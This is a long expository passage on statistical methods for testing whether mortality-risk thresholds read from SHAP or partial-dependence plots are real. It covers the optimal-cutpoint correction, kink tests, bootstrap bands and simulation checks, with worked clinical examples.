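In *Translating Machine Learning Interpretability into Clinical Insights for ICU Mortality Prediction*, Liao and Aagaard (2025) used eICU data from 208 American hospitals to check whether different analyses agreed about which features matter. They made one dataset by filling in missing values and another by excluding patients with missing values.

| Dataset | Patients | Died in intensive care | AUC, random forest | AUC, XGBoost |
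|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in | 130,810 | 5.58% | 0.912 | 0.924 |
| Complete records only | 5,661 | 23.65% | 0.839 | 0.834 |

Lactate, the acidity of arterial blood and body temperature were among the features that consistently predicted death across both datasets, both kinds of model and several explanation methods. This is evidence that their importance doesn't depend on one way of handling missing data.

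It doesn't show that their thresholds agree. As in the ward and intensive-care example, a feature can have the same effect on risk in two datasets but different zero crossings. That could easily happen here, because patients with complete records died about four times as often. Presumably, doctors order more tests for sicker patients. Both datasets also come from the same database, so comparing them doesn't test whether the findings hold in new hospitals.

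### When the same value comes up again

Some thresholds are similar across studies. Han and colleagues reported an LDH cutoff of 344.5 U/L for COVID-19, only 6% below the Wuhan rule's 365 U/L, with a sensitivity of 96.9%. But *Elevated Lactate Dehydrogenase (LDH) level as an independent risk factor* gives 277 U/L for severe disease, and the 534 U/L cutoff for death is nearly twice that. *Changes in lactate dehydrogenase on admission throughout the COVID-19 pandemic* tested a cutoff of 340 U/L on 843 patients. LDH on admission fell as the pandemic went on, and in three of the three-month periods, patients above the cutoff were not significantly more likely to die. Two similar cutoffs from early in the pandemic are therefore weak evidence of a fixed biological limit.

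Xia and colleagues found a turning point for chloride at 100 mEq/L, which matches a cutoff from earlier research on patients with high blood pressure in the lungs. In that research, patients with a chloride of 100 or less six months after diagnosis had a higher risk of death. The match is encouraging because the earlier patients were not selected for being in intensive care. But 100 is a round number, it lies just below the median in the newer study, and both results could come from a risk that falls smoothly as chloride rises.

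Two studies can also report the same threshold but define it differently. King and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both found a creatinine threshold of 1.5 mg/dL. In King and colleagues' study of joint replacement, this was where predicted risk passed a level they had chosen. Xia and colleagues studied very sick patients, whose predicted risk averaged about 23%, and their threshold was the point where creatinine began to raise that prediction.

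A threshold may recur across hospitals because researchers use the same definition of the outcome. In the sepsis study, a patient has liver injury only if INR exceeds 1.5 and bilirubin exceeds 2 mg/dL. A patient whose INR is 1.45 on the first day needs only a small increase to meet the INR criterion. Another hospital that used the same definition would probably also find a threshold near 1.5, whether or not the liver becomes more vulnerable at that value.

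The bend in blood-pressure risk has better support. Lundberg and colleagues found similar bends in a national survey and in a separate group of kidney patients, and the bend in the survey agreed with earlier research.

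## Which statistical tests can show that a threshold exists?

Lundberg and colleagues read both blood-pressure bends from plots, where a smooth curve can look much like a bend. To show that a threshold exists, researchers have to fit competing models of risk to patients' outcomes and show that a model with a bend or a jump fits better than the alternatives. Clinical papers often test a threshold only against a straight line. Many researchers also search for the best threshold and then test it as if they had chosen it in advance.

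### Four descriptions of risk

Let $x$ be a measurement, such as lactate, and let $\tau$ be a possible threshold. These are four ways in which the log-odds of death could depend on $x$:

| Description | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bx$ |
| Smooth curve | $a + s(x)$ |
| Bend | $a + bx + c\,(x-\tau)_+$ |
| Jump | $a + bx + d\,\mathbf{1}(x>\tau)$ |

The smooth curve $s(x)$ is usually a spline. The term $(x-\tau)_+$ is zero up to $\tau$ and equals $x-\tau$ above it, so the slope changes from $b$ to $b+c$ at $\tau$ without a jump in the log-odds. *First-passage-based boundary estimation in functional data* calls this the hinge formulation. The term $\mathbf{1}(x>\tau)$ is 1 above $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the log-odds jump by $d$ at $\tau$.

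The bend formula becomes a straight line when $c = 0$, and the jump formula does when $d = 0$. To test for a bend, we therefore test whether $c$ differs from zero. But the best-fitting $c$ usually also differs from zero when the true curve is smooth but not straight. In a large enough study, the test will then reject the straight line in favor of a bend that doesn't exist.

Suppose that the log-odds follow a parabola in lactate, which curves equally at every value, and that patients' lactate values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 mmol/L. The best-fitting bend by least squares is at 5, the middle of the range, and it accounts for 94% of the parabola's departure from a straight line. The bend's location depends on the range of the data, as a tree's single split does, so it moves to 3 if lactate runs only from 0 to 6. A researcher would be right to reject the straight line, but patients'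 risk does not change abruptly at either value.

A parabola accounts for all but 1/16 of the bend's departure from a straight line, so telling the two apart takes roughly 16 times as many patients as showing that risk isn't linear.

### Comparing a bend with a smooth curve

The usual likelihood ratio test can't compare a spline with a bend, because neither is a special case of the other. Researchers can instead compare Akaike's information criterion (AIC), $2k - 2\ell$, where $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the outcomes. A lower AIC is better.

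Many clinical papers use a restricted cubic spline, which is a spline with straight ends. With four knots, it uses three parameters for the measurement. A model with one bend also uses three, for the slope, the change in slope and the location of the bend. The AIC therefore favors whichever model has the higher log-likelihood, and a researcher who has fitted both can report the comparison in one line.

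Researchers can calculate a p-value by simulation. They generate many sets of outcomes from the fitted smooth curve, then fit both the smooth model and the model with a bend to each set. The p-value is the proportion of sets in which the model with a bend fits better than the smooth model by at least as much as it did in the real data. If the p-value is small, the smooth curve is a poor explanation for the better fit of the model with a bend.

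### The best of many cutoffs

Cancer researchers have long used a simpler method to look for thresholds. They try each observed value of a tumor marker as a cutoff, compare survival above and below it, and report the cutoff with the smallest p-value, often calling it "optimal". In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) argued that "minimum P-value method" is a better name for this approach.

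A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the marker has nothing to do with survival. Ten independent tests give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. Neighboring cutoffs divide the patients almost identically, so testing 100 of them produces fewer false alarms than 100 independent tests would, but still many more than a single test. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, warned against searching for a cutoff this way. Altman later reported their main figures in a letter. The search has a false-positive rate of around 40%, and a p-value of .002 found this way is equivalent to only about .05 from a single test.

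Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher showed this in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, using data on 109 patients with breast cancer. The marker was S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumor cells that are copying their DNA. They shuffled the marker values among the patients, which destroys any relation to survival, and then searched for the best cutoff. They got a "significant" result in 44 of 100 shuffles.

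### From 3.84 to 9.3

Holländer and colleagues use a correction that Lausen and Schumacher published in 1992. Let $z$ be the test statistic at the best cutoff, $\varphi$ the normal density, and $\varepsilon$ the share of patients at each end of the range whose values the researchers don't try as cutoffs. The corrected p-value is approximately

$$p_{\text{cor}} = \varphi(z)\Big(z - \frac1z\Big)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{4\varphi(z)}{z}$$

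Suppose a researcher tries every cutoff between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the best one has a chi-square statistic of 6. The ordinary p-value is .014. For the correction, $z = \sqrt6 = 2.45$, $\varphi(z) = 0.0199$ and the logarithm is $\ln 81 = 4.39$. The two terms are 0.178 and 0.032, which add up to a corrected p-value of .21.

Solving the formula for a corrected p-value of .05 gives the chi-square statistic that the best cutoff needs:

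| How the researcher chose the cutoff | Chi-square needed | Ordinary p-value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, fixed in advance | 3.84 | .05 |
| Best between the 10th and 90th percentiles | 9.3 | .0023 |
| Best between the 5th and 95th percentiles | 9.9 | .0016 |

In the real breast cancer data, the best cutoff was an S-phase fraction of 10.7%, with a p-value of .007 before correction and .123 after. When Holländer and colleagues applied the correction to the 100 shuffles, 5 remained significant, as expected at the 5% level.

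The search also exaggerates the size of the effect and makes a confidence interval that ignores it too narrow. Patients above 10.7% appeared to have 2.4 times the risk of relapse or death, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.4. Holländer and colleagues shrank the estimate to 2.1 and repeated the search in resampled data to get an interval that accounted for it, which ran from 0.7 to 6.0.

### Published cutoffs after correction

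Altman corrected results from recent issues of the *British Journal of Cancer*. In a study of two markers in breast cancer, the correction raised one p-value from .0224 to .29 and the other from .0028 to .06. The original researchers had concluded that the second marker, again S-phase fraction, was the strongest predictor of relapse. Altman also cited a review of 11 studies of another marker, cathepsin D, in which the cutoffs ranged from 24 to 78 pmol/mg. Searching each dataset for its own best cutoff may explain part of that spread.

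The problem persists, although some researchers now check their own findings for it. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) describes a search for the best cutoff in one gene's activity in three groups of patients with brain tumors. In two groups, high activity seemed to raise the risk of death by about 80%, but correction raised the p-values from .0041 and .0295 to .094 and .498. In the third group, high activity looked protective at the best cutoff. The cutoffs fell at the 25th percentile, near the median and at the 67th percentile, which is what a search through noise would produce.

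Correcting p-values still leaves researchers some choice. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days*, a study of vascular surgery, computed corrected p-values for cutoffs in two blood markers of heart strain and judged significance by the smaller of two corrected values. Using the smaller value is far better than not correcting at all, but it brings back a little of the selection that the correction formulas remove.

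Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the cutoff beforehand. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that splitting patients at the median or another prespecified percentile introduces no bias, though it loses information.

Reading a threshold from a SHAP or PD plot is also a search, even if the researcher computes no p-values. Comparing patients above and below that threshold in the same data, and requiring a chi-square of only 3.84, repeats the old mistake of ignoring the search. The 9.3 in the table is a reasonable substitute if the researcher would have accepted a threshold anywhere in the middle 80% of patients. 3.84 is correct when the comparison uses patients whose data were not used to choose the threshold.

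Even a corrected p-value doesn't show that risk jumps at the cutoff. The correction's null hypothesis is that the measurement has no relation to the outcome. If risk rises in a straight line, patients above almost any cutoff do worse than patients below it, and a large study will find a highly significant "optimal" cutoff.

### Tests for a bend at an unknown value

A test for a bend uses a better null hypothesis, a straight line with any slope. But if $c = 0$, the location $\tau$ drops out of the formula, so every value of $\tau$ gives the same straight line. The standard tables for likelihood ratio tests are valid only when this doesn't happen, so they give p-values that are too small when the researcher has searched for $\tau$.

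The statistician R. B. Davies worked out a solution in 1977 and extended it in 1987. The version in the statistical software R works for logistic regression as well as ordinary regression. It tests for a change in slope at several candidate values, ten by default, and then corrects the smallest p-value. For large samples the correction is

$$p \le p_{\min} + V\,\varphi(M)$$

where $M$ is the largest of the test statistics and $V$ is the total distance they travel, up and down, as the candidate value moves across the range.

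Suppose the statistic is 0.4 for a bend at low lactate, then rises to 2.4 and falls to 1.0 as the bend moves to higher lactate. The smallest p-value, .016, looks significant. The statistic rose by 2.0 and fell by 1.4, so $V = 3.4$. Since $\varphi(2.4) = 0.022$, the correction adds .076, and the p-value becomes about .09.

R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* describes the test as slightly conservative because the formula gives an upper bound. It also warns against using the test to estimate where the bend is, since the test examines only a few candidate values.

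Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, gets the p-value by simulation instead:

1. Fit the straight line and the best-fitting bend. Record $T = n(\tilde\sigma^2 - \hat\sigma^2)/\hat\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\tilde\sigma^2$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the average squared errors of the line and the bend.
2. Create artificial outcomes without a bend by multiplying each error from the straight-line fit by a random number from a standard normal distribution.
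3. Search for the best bend in the artificial data and compute $T$ again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real data.

Every artificial dataset gets its own search, so the p-value allows for the search in the real one.

Hansen tested a well-known claim from economics that growth slows once government debt passes a threshold. In 218 years of American data, the best-fitting bend was at a debt of 43.8% of national income, and $T$ was 5.66. The standard chi-square table with one degree of freedom would give a p-value of .017, but the simulation gave .15.

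This doesn't rule out the bend. In further simulations, Hansen's test detected a bend of the estimated size only about 70% of the time, even at the lenient 10% significance level, and Hansen calls the result inconclusive. Tests in clinical studies with few patients above the proposed threshold also have low power.

### How precisely can data locate a bend?

A segmented regression is a model made of straight lines that meet at breakpoints. Some programs try a grid of values for the breakpoint $\tau$ and keep the one that fits best. The package *segmented*, from the R Project (2024), starts from a guess, improves it step by step, and reports a standard error for each breakpoint. Neither approach establishes that a breakpoint exists, because the software can report one with a standard error even when risk follows a smooth curve.

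The usual interval for a breakpoint $\tau$, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, can be much too narrow. In Hansen's simulations, 90% intervals of this kind contained the true breakpoint as little as 67% of the time. A better interval contains every value of $\tau$ that fits nearly as well as the best one. In a clinical model, an approximate 95% interval contains all values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 (half of 3.84) of the maximum. Hansen recommends setting this cutoff by simulation, and the resulting intervals contained the true breakpoint 87% to 91% of the time.

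For the debt data, Hansen's threshold estimate was 43.8%, with a 90% interval from 31% to 70%. The search stopped at 70%, so the data did not really set an upper limit. Reporting only the estimate would hide this uncertainty.

Precision also depends on whether the model allows a jump. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing Continuity*, compare how fast the error in $\tau$ shrinks as data accumulate. Their results translate into the amount of data needed to halve the error:

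| True shape | Model the researcher fits | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Allows a jump | 2 times as much |
| Bend | Allows only a bend | 4 times as much |
| Bend | Allows a jump | 8 times as much |

They proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate than the one in the last row if the researcher doesn't know whether the threshold is a jump or a bend. A small study that leaves this question open is therefore likely to produce a wide interval.

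### Jump or bend?

Hidalgo and colleagues point out that ordinary threshold tests can't tell a jump from a bend, and they developed a test that can. It fits a straight line on each side of the threshold $\tau$, allowing a jump between them, then fits the model again with the lines forced to join at $\tau$. If joining the lines worsens the fit much more than it does in simulated data with a true bend, the test rejects the bend.

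They applied the test to Hansen's debt data, and it rejected a bend in favor of a jump. Hansen had assumed a bend without testing for it, knowing of no test for that assumption. The estimate of 43.8% therefore depended on a shape that the same data contradict.

The new test assumes that a threshold exists and doesn't allow for smooth curves, so a steep S-shaped curve could be mistaken for a jump. *chngpt*, which describes another R package for threshold models, notes that a jump model can still be a useful approximation when the true process is continuous but shifts suddenly over a short range. The approximation may be good enough for a clinician, but it can't support a claim that something in the body switches at an exact value.

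### A depression score of 11

In many clinical papers, researchers test for a threshold with a two-piece regression, which is the same model as the bend formula. They try many values of $\tau$, keep the one with the highest likelihood, and use a likelihood ratio test to compare the two-piece model with a straight line.

*Nonlinear PHQ-9 thresholds and mortality in cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome* (Lin and Qu, 2026) did this for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The study followed 27,673 American adults for a median of almost eight years. Most had heart, kidney or metabolic disease or risk factors for it. The best turning point was a score of 11, with a 95% interval from 7 to 12. The death rate rose by 3% with each extra point below 11 and fell by 1% with each extra point above it (interval from a 5% decrease to a 2% increase).

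The likelihood ratio test gave p = .054 for death from any cause. That is not significant at the 5% level the researchers had set, even before correcting for the search for a threshold. The abstract nevertheless reports "a significant inflection point" at 11. For death from cardiovascular disease, the test gave p = .008.

In their abstract, Lin and Qu support the turning point by noting that the effect was significant below 11 and not significant above it. This is weak evidence of a bend. The average score was 2.9, and fewer than a tenth of the participants scored 10 or more, so the slope above 11 would be uncertain even if it were the same as the slope below. Lin and Qu advise caution about the flattening at high scores for the same reason. They found the same turning point after filling in missing data differently, but that check uses the same deaths and doesn't account for the search for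 the turning point.

### A nutrition score of 3.6 and a body shape of 5.68

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Association between controlling nutritional status (CONUT) and all-cause mortality*, studied 931 older patients with a flare-up of chronic lung disease in a Beijing hospital, 154 of whom died within three years. The CONUT score adds up points for low albumin, low cholesterol and few lymphocytes, so a higher score means worse nutrition. Using a two-piece regression, they estimated that the slope changed at a score of 3.6. The score had no clear effect on the death rate below that value, and each point above it raised the rate by 57% (95% interval 21% to 105%).

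CONUT scores are whole numbers, so no patient can score 3.6. That breakpoint is where the two fitted lines meet, between patients who scored 3 and those who scored 4. Li and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for it. Only 80 patients scored 5 or more, so the line above the breakpoint is based on few people, and the interval could easily cover several points.

They also fitted a spline, and its test for a nonlinear relation gave p = .003, the same as the two-piece regression. Both tests reject the same straight-line model, so the two results are not independent support for a bend at 3.6.

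*Association of Body Roundness Index with all-cause and cardiovascular mortality* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined an index of body shape based on waist and height. Among 18,984 American adults, a spline showed a U-shaped relation between the index and death from any cause, with the lowest death rate at an index of about 5.5. A two-piece regression then placed the bend at 5.68 and fit better than a straight line (p < .0001). For each one-unit increase in the index, the death rate fell by 10% below the bend and rose by 12% above it.

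Fitting two straight lines to a smooth U produces a V with its point near the bottom of the U, so we would expect a bend at 5.68 even if the U is perfectly smooth. He and colleagues used the spline only to decide whether to look for a threshold. After the spline test rejected the straight line, they compared the two-piece model with the straight line again, not with the spline.

None of the three papers describes a correction for the search. Davies' formula gives a rough idea of how much a correction would matter. The papers don't report $V$, so the table assumes that the test statistic starts at zero, rises to a single peak and returns to zero.

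| Study and outcome | Breakpoint | 95% interval | Reported p-value | Rough corrected p-value | Compared with a smooth curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Qu, any death | 11 | 7 to 12 | .054 | .29 | No |
| Lin and Qu, cardiovascular death | 11 | 7 to 12 | .008 | .07 | No |
| Li and colleagues, any death | 3.6 | Not reported | .003 | .03 | No |
| He and colleagues, any death | 5.68 | Not reported | < .0001 | < .002 | No |

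The corrected values could be lower if the statistic moved less than this, or higher if it moved more. For cardiovascular death in Lin and Qu's study, a statistic that started and ended at 1 would give .047 instead of .07, so that result is borderline. The results for nutrition and body shape probably remain significant after the correction. Those results are good evidence that risk doesn't follow a straight line, but the papers give no evidence that it bends at one value instead of curving gradually.

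### Testing a step in a tree-based curve

Lengerich and colleagues, who searched hospital data for signs of treatment cutoffs, tested jumps directly on the stepped curves of a tree-based GAM. Write $t_j$ for the value at which a step begins and $y_j$ for its height. To test the jump at $t_j$, they replace the curve $f$ between the two neighboring values by a sloping line:

$$\tilde f(x) = y_{j-1} + \frac{x - t_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}\,(y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}), \qquad t_{j-1} \le x < t_{j+1}$$

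Everywhere else, $\tilde f$ is the same as $f$. The test statistic is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$T = \ell(f) - \ell(\tilde f)$$

A positive $T$ means that the stepped curve fits the outcomes better than the locally straightened one. (The paper's last line simplifies this to a sum that leaves out part of the logistic log-likelihood, so anyone who applies the test should use the full difference.)

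Unlike the two-piece regressions, this test leaves the rest of the curve as it is, so a gradual curve elsewhere in the range doesn't show up as a jump at $t_j$. However, the researchers don't describe using separate patients for the test. The model's steps were fitted to the same outcomes used to judge them, while the sloping line isn't refitted, which gives the steps an advantage.

For example, suppose the true risk of death is 10% at every lactate level, and three neighboring intervals contain 100 patients each. By chance, 8, 14 and 9 die. A model that follows the data closely predicts 8%, 14% and 9%. To test the jump between the first two intervals, we compare it with a line that rises from 8% to 9% across both. $T$ is about +1.5 on these patients, which favors the step, but about −0.7 on new patients with the expected ten deaths in each interval, which favors the line.

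Lengerich and colleagues' model averages over resamples of the patients, which should reduce this bias but not remove it, since every resample draws on the same outcomes. The resamples provide a confidence interval for $T$, but that interval measures how much $T$ varies, not how large $T$ would be if there were no jump. An interval entirely above zero is therefore weaker evidence of a jump than it seems.

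The formula may also be biased toward steps in a way that more data wouldn't fix. Suppose risk rises in a straight line by 2 percentage points per mmol/L, and the model's steps are 1 mmol/L wide. It predicts 7% between 3 and 4, 9% between 4 and 5, and 11% between 5 and 6, which are the correct averages for those intervals. If $y_j$ is the height of the step that begins at $t_j$, as it appears to be in the formula, the sloping line runs from 7% at 3 to 11% at 5, while the true risk runs from 6% to 10%. The line is 1 percentage point too high everywhere, so the steps fit better even though the true relationship is a straight line. Narrower steps reduce this error, and placing each height at the middle of its step removes it.

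Computing $T$ on patients not used to fit the model would remove the advantage gained by reusing the outcomes. Some values of $T$ would still be high by chance because the search covers every step of every curve, so the largest would need a correction, as the best of many cutoffs does.

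## How can the plot itself be checked before a threshold is reported?

A threshold read from a PD or SHAP plot comes at the end of a long analysis. Researchers fill in missing values, tune and fit a model, draw a curve and pick a point on it, and any of these steps can create a threshold or move one. A breakpoint test examines only the patients' outcomes. To check the analysis as well, researchers can repeat it on altered data and see whether the threshold comes back, or whether one appears when there is none to find. These are the main checks, roughly in order of cost:

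| Check | Extra models to fit | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the reading rule in advance | None | Whether the researcher switched rules after seeing the curve | A false jump in the curve |
| Count patients along the axis | None | A jump that rests on a few people | Errors where patients are plentiful |
| Compare PD, ICE, ALE and SHAP curves | None | Unrealistic combinations of values, differing subgroups | Anything wrong with the model itself |
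| Refit on resampled patients | 15 to 200 | A threshold that depends on who was in the sample | Errors that every refit repeats |
| Fit other types of model | A few, or a few per resample | A jump that only one type of model produces | Errors in the data |
| Simulate patients without a threshold | About 500 | A jump that the analysis often produces from smooth risk | Filled-in values, treatment cutoffs |

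### Checks that need no new model

Before drawing the curve, researchers should write down the rule they will use to read a threshold from it, along with the scale, the background data and the range of values to search. In the respiratory-rate example, different rules gave thresholds from 25.6 to 38.8 breaths per minute on the same curve, so a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the curve can also pick the threshold.

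Below the curve, researchers can draw a histogram of the patients with measured values and give the number of deaths in each interval. If 12% of patients die, the standard error of the death rate is 4.6 percentage points in an interval of 50 patients and 1.6 points in an interval of 400. A 5-point difference between neighboring intervals could therefore easily be due to chance if each contains 50 patients, but is hard to attribute to chance if each contains 400.

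Comparing the four kinds of curve can then narrow down what a jump means. A jump that nearly disappears in the ALE curve probably comes from combinations of values that few patients have, and one that appears in only some of the ICE curves applies only to a subgroup. Even if all the curves jump at the same value, they describe a single fitted model, which may be wrong.

### Significance tests on SHAP values

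Kim and colleagues designed their CLE-SH package to replace reading by eye with statistical tests. It needs only the patients' feature values and SHAP values, so it is also cheap. If a feature has ten or fewer distinct values, the package groups patients by value and tests two things:

- whether a group's SHAP values differ from zero on average, using a t-test if they are normally distributed and a Wilcoxon test otherwise
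- whether the groups differ from each other, using a t-test or Mann-Whitney test for two groups and analysis of variance or a Kruskal-Wallis test for more

For features with more than ten distinct values, the method fits a line, a parabola and a sigmoid to the SHAP values. It discards shapes whose main coefficient is not significant and keeps the remaining one with the smallest error. It then splits the patients by a second feature and tests whether the fitted curves differ.

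These tests treat SHAP values as independent measurements, but the values all come from one fitted model, and the tests don't account for uncertainty in that model. Suppose lactate has no effect on the risk of death, but an additive model happens to learn a tiny step up of 0.02 in log-odds at 4 mmol/L. If 500 patients are below 4 and 500 above, the SHAP values are −0.01 for everyone in the lower group and +0.01 for everyone in the upper group. The groups don't overlap, so a Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of practically zero, even though a model trained on other patients might have a step down at 4, or no step.

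The researcher could shrink the p-value further by computing SHAP values for another 10,000 patients, without knowing which of them died. Outcomes affect these tests only through the fitted model, so extra SHAP values add no evidence about risk.

Kim and colleagues took SHAP values from five-fold cross-validation, so the values came from five models instead of one. That helps only a little, because any two of the models share three quarters of their training patients. Kim and colleagues do warn that SHAP values depend on the model, and that even negligible effects will be statistically significant in very large datasets.

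The same gap exists in other work on SHAP. Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024) note in *Variational Shapley Network* that researchers commonly treat Shapley values as fixed numbers, and that existing uncertainty estimates mainly cover the error from approximating them by random sampling. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals that also account for the uncertainty in estimating the SHAP curve from data. These intervals are for averages over all patients, such as a feature's mean squared SHAP value, so they can be used to judge how much a feature matters but not to locate its threshold.

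### Refitting on resampled patients

To find out how different the model could have been, researchers can draw a new sample from their own patients and repeat the whole analysis on it, including filling in missing values, selecting features, tuning and adding synthetic patients. They then read the threshold from the new plot using the same rule as before. After 200 repeats, they can report the range that contains the middle 90% of the thresholds and how often the threshold fell close to the original one.

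The thresholds from individual refits are more informative than their average. If the curve jumps at a lactate of 3.5 in half of the refits and at 4.5 in the other half, the average threshold is 4.0, where none of the curves jump.

A bootstrap sample is as large as the original and drawn with replacement, so some patients appear in it several times. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) warn in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data* that copies of one patient can then end up in both the training and the validation data when the researcher tunes the model. Drawing about 63% of the patients without replacement avoids this.

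Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, bootstrap both the model fitting and the drawing of the PD curve. They study house prices, but their method is useful for checking thresholds because it puts intervals around the curve's slope as well as its height, and a bend is a change in slope. A jump is a difference between two nearby heights. Refitting may shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so a wide band around the height doesn't rule out a stable jump, and a narrow band doesn't establish one. Researchers should therefore calculate the jump in each refit and report how much it varies.

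### Why a band around one model's curve is too narrow

Many PD plots have a confidence band, which readers may take as the curve's margin of error. Molnar and colleagues show that such a band can account for only a small part of the error. In their example, a researcher fits a random forest to data on 918 people to predict heart disease. The researcher then plots predicted risk against age, using a version of PD that fills in the other features with values typical of people that age. The curve rises with age and has a small bump somewhere between 50 and 55.

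A band around this one curve, like the band in the prostate cancer study, treats the fitted model as fixed and reflects only the number of patients averaged. When Molnar and colleagues refitted the forest 15 times on resampled data and averaged the curves, the band widened and the bump became smoother. They attribute part of the bump to uncertainty in fitting the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) compares bands with and without model error for school grades and finds that model error accounts for most of the uncertainty.

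Refitting alone doesn't fix the width of the band, because the refits share patients. With $m$ refits whose heights at some feature value have variance $s^2$, the usual formula for the variance of their average is $s^2/m$. This would be right if each refit used new patients. Molnar and colleagues instead use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed for a related problem:

$$\left(\frac1m + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2$$

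Here $n_1$ is the number of patients used to train each model and $n_2$ is the number left over to draw its curve. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the patients in training, the standard error is $0.26s$ without the correction and $0.81s$ with it, so the corrected band is about three times as wide. Without the correction, a researcher could make the band as narrow as they liked by refitting more often on the same patients.

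Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on simulated data, using linear models, single trees and random forests. A 95% band should contain its target 95% of the time:

| How the researcher gets the 15 refits | Share of bands that contain the target |
|---|---|
| New data for every refit | 95% |
| Bootstrap, no correction | 38% to 59% |
| Bootstrap, corrected | 86% to 98% |
| Subsampling, no correction | 33% to 51% |
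| Subsampling, corrected | 80% to 95% |

They recommend about 15 refits and the bootstrap, which tends to make the bands too wide rather than too narrow. They also tested bands that account for uncertainty in the model but not for the limited number of patients in the average. Those bands contained their target only 34% to 71% of the time, so a good band must account for both.

These tests check whether the band covers the average curve that this type of model would produce, not the true curve. If the model is wrong in the same way every time, the band will be in the wrong place even if it does well in these tests. The bands are also pointwise, meaning that each covers the curve at one feature value, not the whole curve at once.

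Refitting a large model can be slow. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes SHAP intervals that can be computed without retraining, as a stand-in for the variation between bootstrap refits. These intervals may be useful for a first look, but they don't show how far a threshold would move.

### Missing values belong inside the loop

If researchers fill in missing values once and then refit the model many times, they treat the same guesses as measurements in every refit. Golchian and Wright (2025) simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with 10%, 20% or 40% of values missing in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*. They found that filling each gap once generally made the intervals around PD curves and SHAP importance scores too narrow.

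Multiple imputation usually did better. It fills in the missing values several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis on each completed dataset and combines the results. Differences between the imputed values therefore widen the interval.

Golchian and Wright also deleted 40% of the values from a complete dataset on 1,599 red wines. In the complete data, predicted quality rises with alcohol content up to about 12% and then levels off, the kind of plateau that clinical researchers report as a threshold. After multiple imputation, the PD curve stayed close to the original and its band was mostly wider, as it should be with less information. When they filled the gaps with the mean instead, the curve was off at low and high alcohol levels, but its band was mostly narrower than with the complete data, so readers would have been most confident in the least accurate curve.

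Refitting the model 15 times for each of 40 imputations requires 600 models. A study with few missing values needs fewer imputations, and Golchian and Wright used 10 when 10% of the values were missing.

### Trying other types of model

Fitting a second type of model can expose a mistake that every refit of the first one shares. In Heiß and colleagues' simulation with two highly correlated features, a researcher who fitted both XGBoost and the spline GAM would have seen that their curves disagreed, but would not have known which model to believe.

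It therefore makes sense to repeat the refits with at least one smooth model and one tree ensemble, and to report the range of thresholds for each. Cook and colleagues compare neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting in this way. The band in *Beyond the Single-Best Model* comes from resampling equally good models of one dataset, not patients, so it measures only the variation between those models.

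Different types of model can agree on a false threshold if it comes from the data, as with the dip at the average used to fill in missing values.

### Simulating patients without a threshold

Refitting shows whether a jump is stable, but not how often the analysis would find a jump that large if risk were smooth. To measure this, researchers can simulate outcomes for their own patients from a model without a threshold:

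1. Choose a measure of the jump, such as the largest rise in the PD curve over any 0.5 mmol/L of lactate, and calculate it for the real data.
2. Fit a model in which risk changes smoothly with lactate, and use it to calculate each patient's probability of death.
3. Draw a new outcome for each patient at random, using that probability. Leave all the features as recorded.
4. Rerun the full analysis on the simulated outcomes, including tuning, and record the largest jump.
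5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, say 500 times.

Statisticians call this a parametric bootstrap. Suppose the largest jump in the real data is 0.40 in log-odds, and 60 of the 500 simulated runs produce a jump at least that large. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{60+1}{500+1} = \frac{61}{501} \approx 0.12$$

Even when risk is smooth, the analysis produces a jump of this size about one time in eight, so the jump is weak evidence of a threshold.

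Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. If there is no threshold, the real jump is just one more draw from the same distribution as the 500 simulated ones, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 501. The chance that it ranks in the top 61 is 61/501. Using 60/500 would hardly matter here, but if no simulated jump were as large as the real one, that formula would give a p-value of zero. The correct value is 1/501, or about .002. (The formula is exact when the no-threshold model is known. Here researchers have to estimate it, so the p-value is approximate.)

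The p-value already accounts for the search, because each run searches the whole curve. If the researchers looked at 20 features and reported the most striking jump, they should record the largest jump across all 20 in every run.

The test's result depends on how flexible the smooth model is. If its curve is too stiff to follow a steep but gradual rise, the simulated jumps will be too small and the p-value too low. If the curve is flexible enough to follow a real jump, the simulated data will contain nearly the same jump, and the test will fail to detect it. Researchers can try two or three degrees of smoothness and report all the results.

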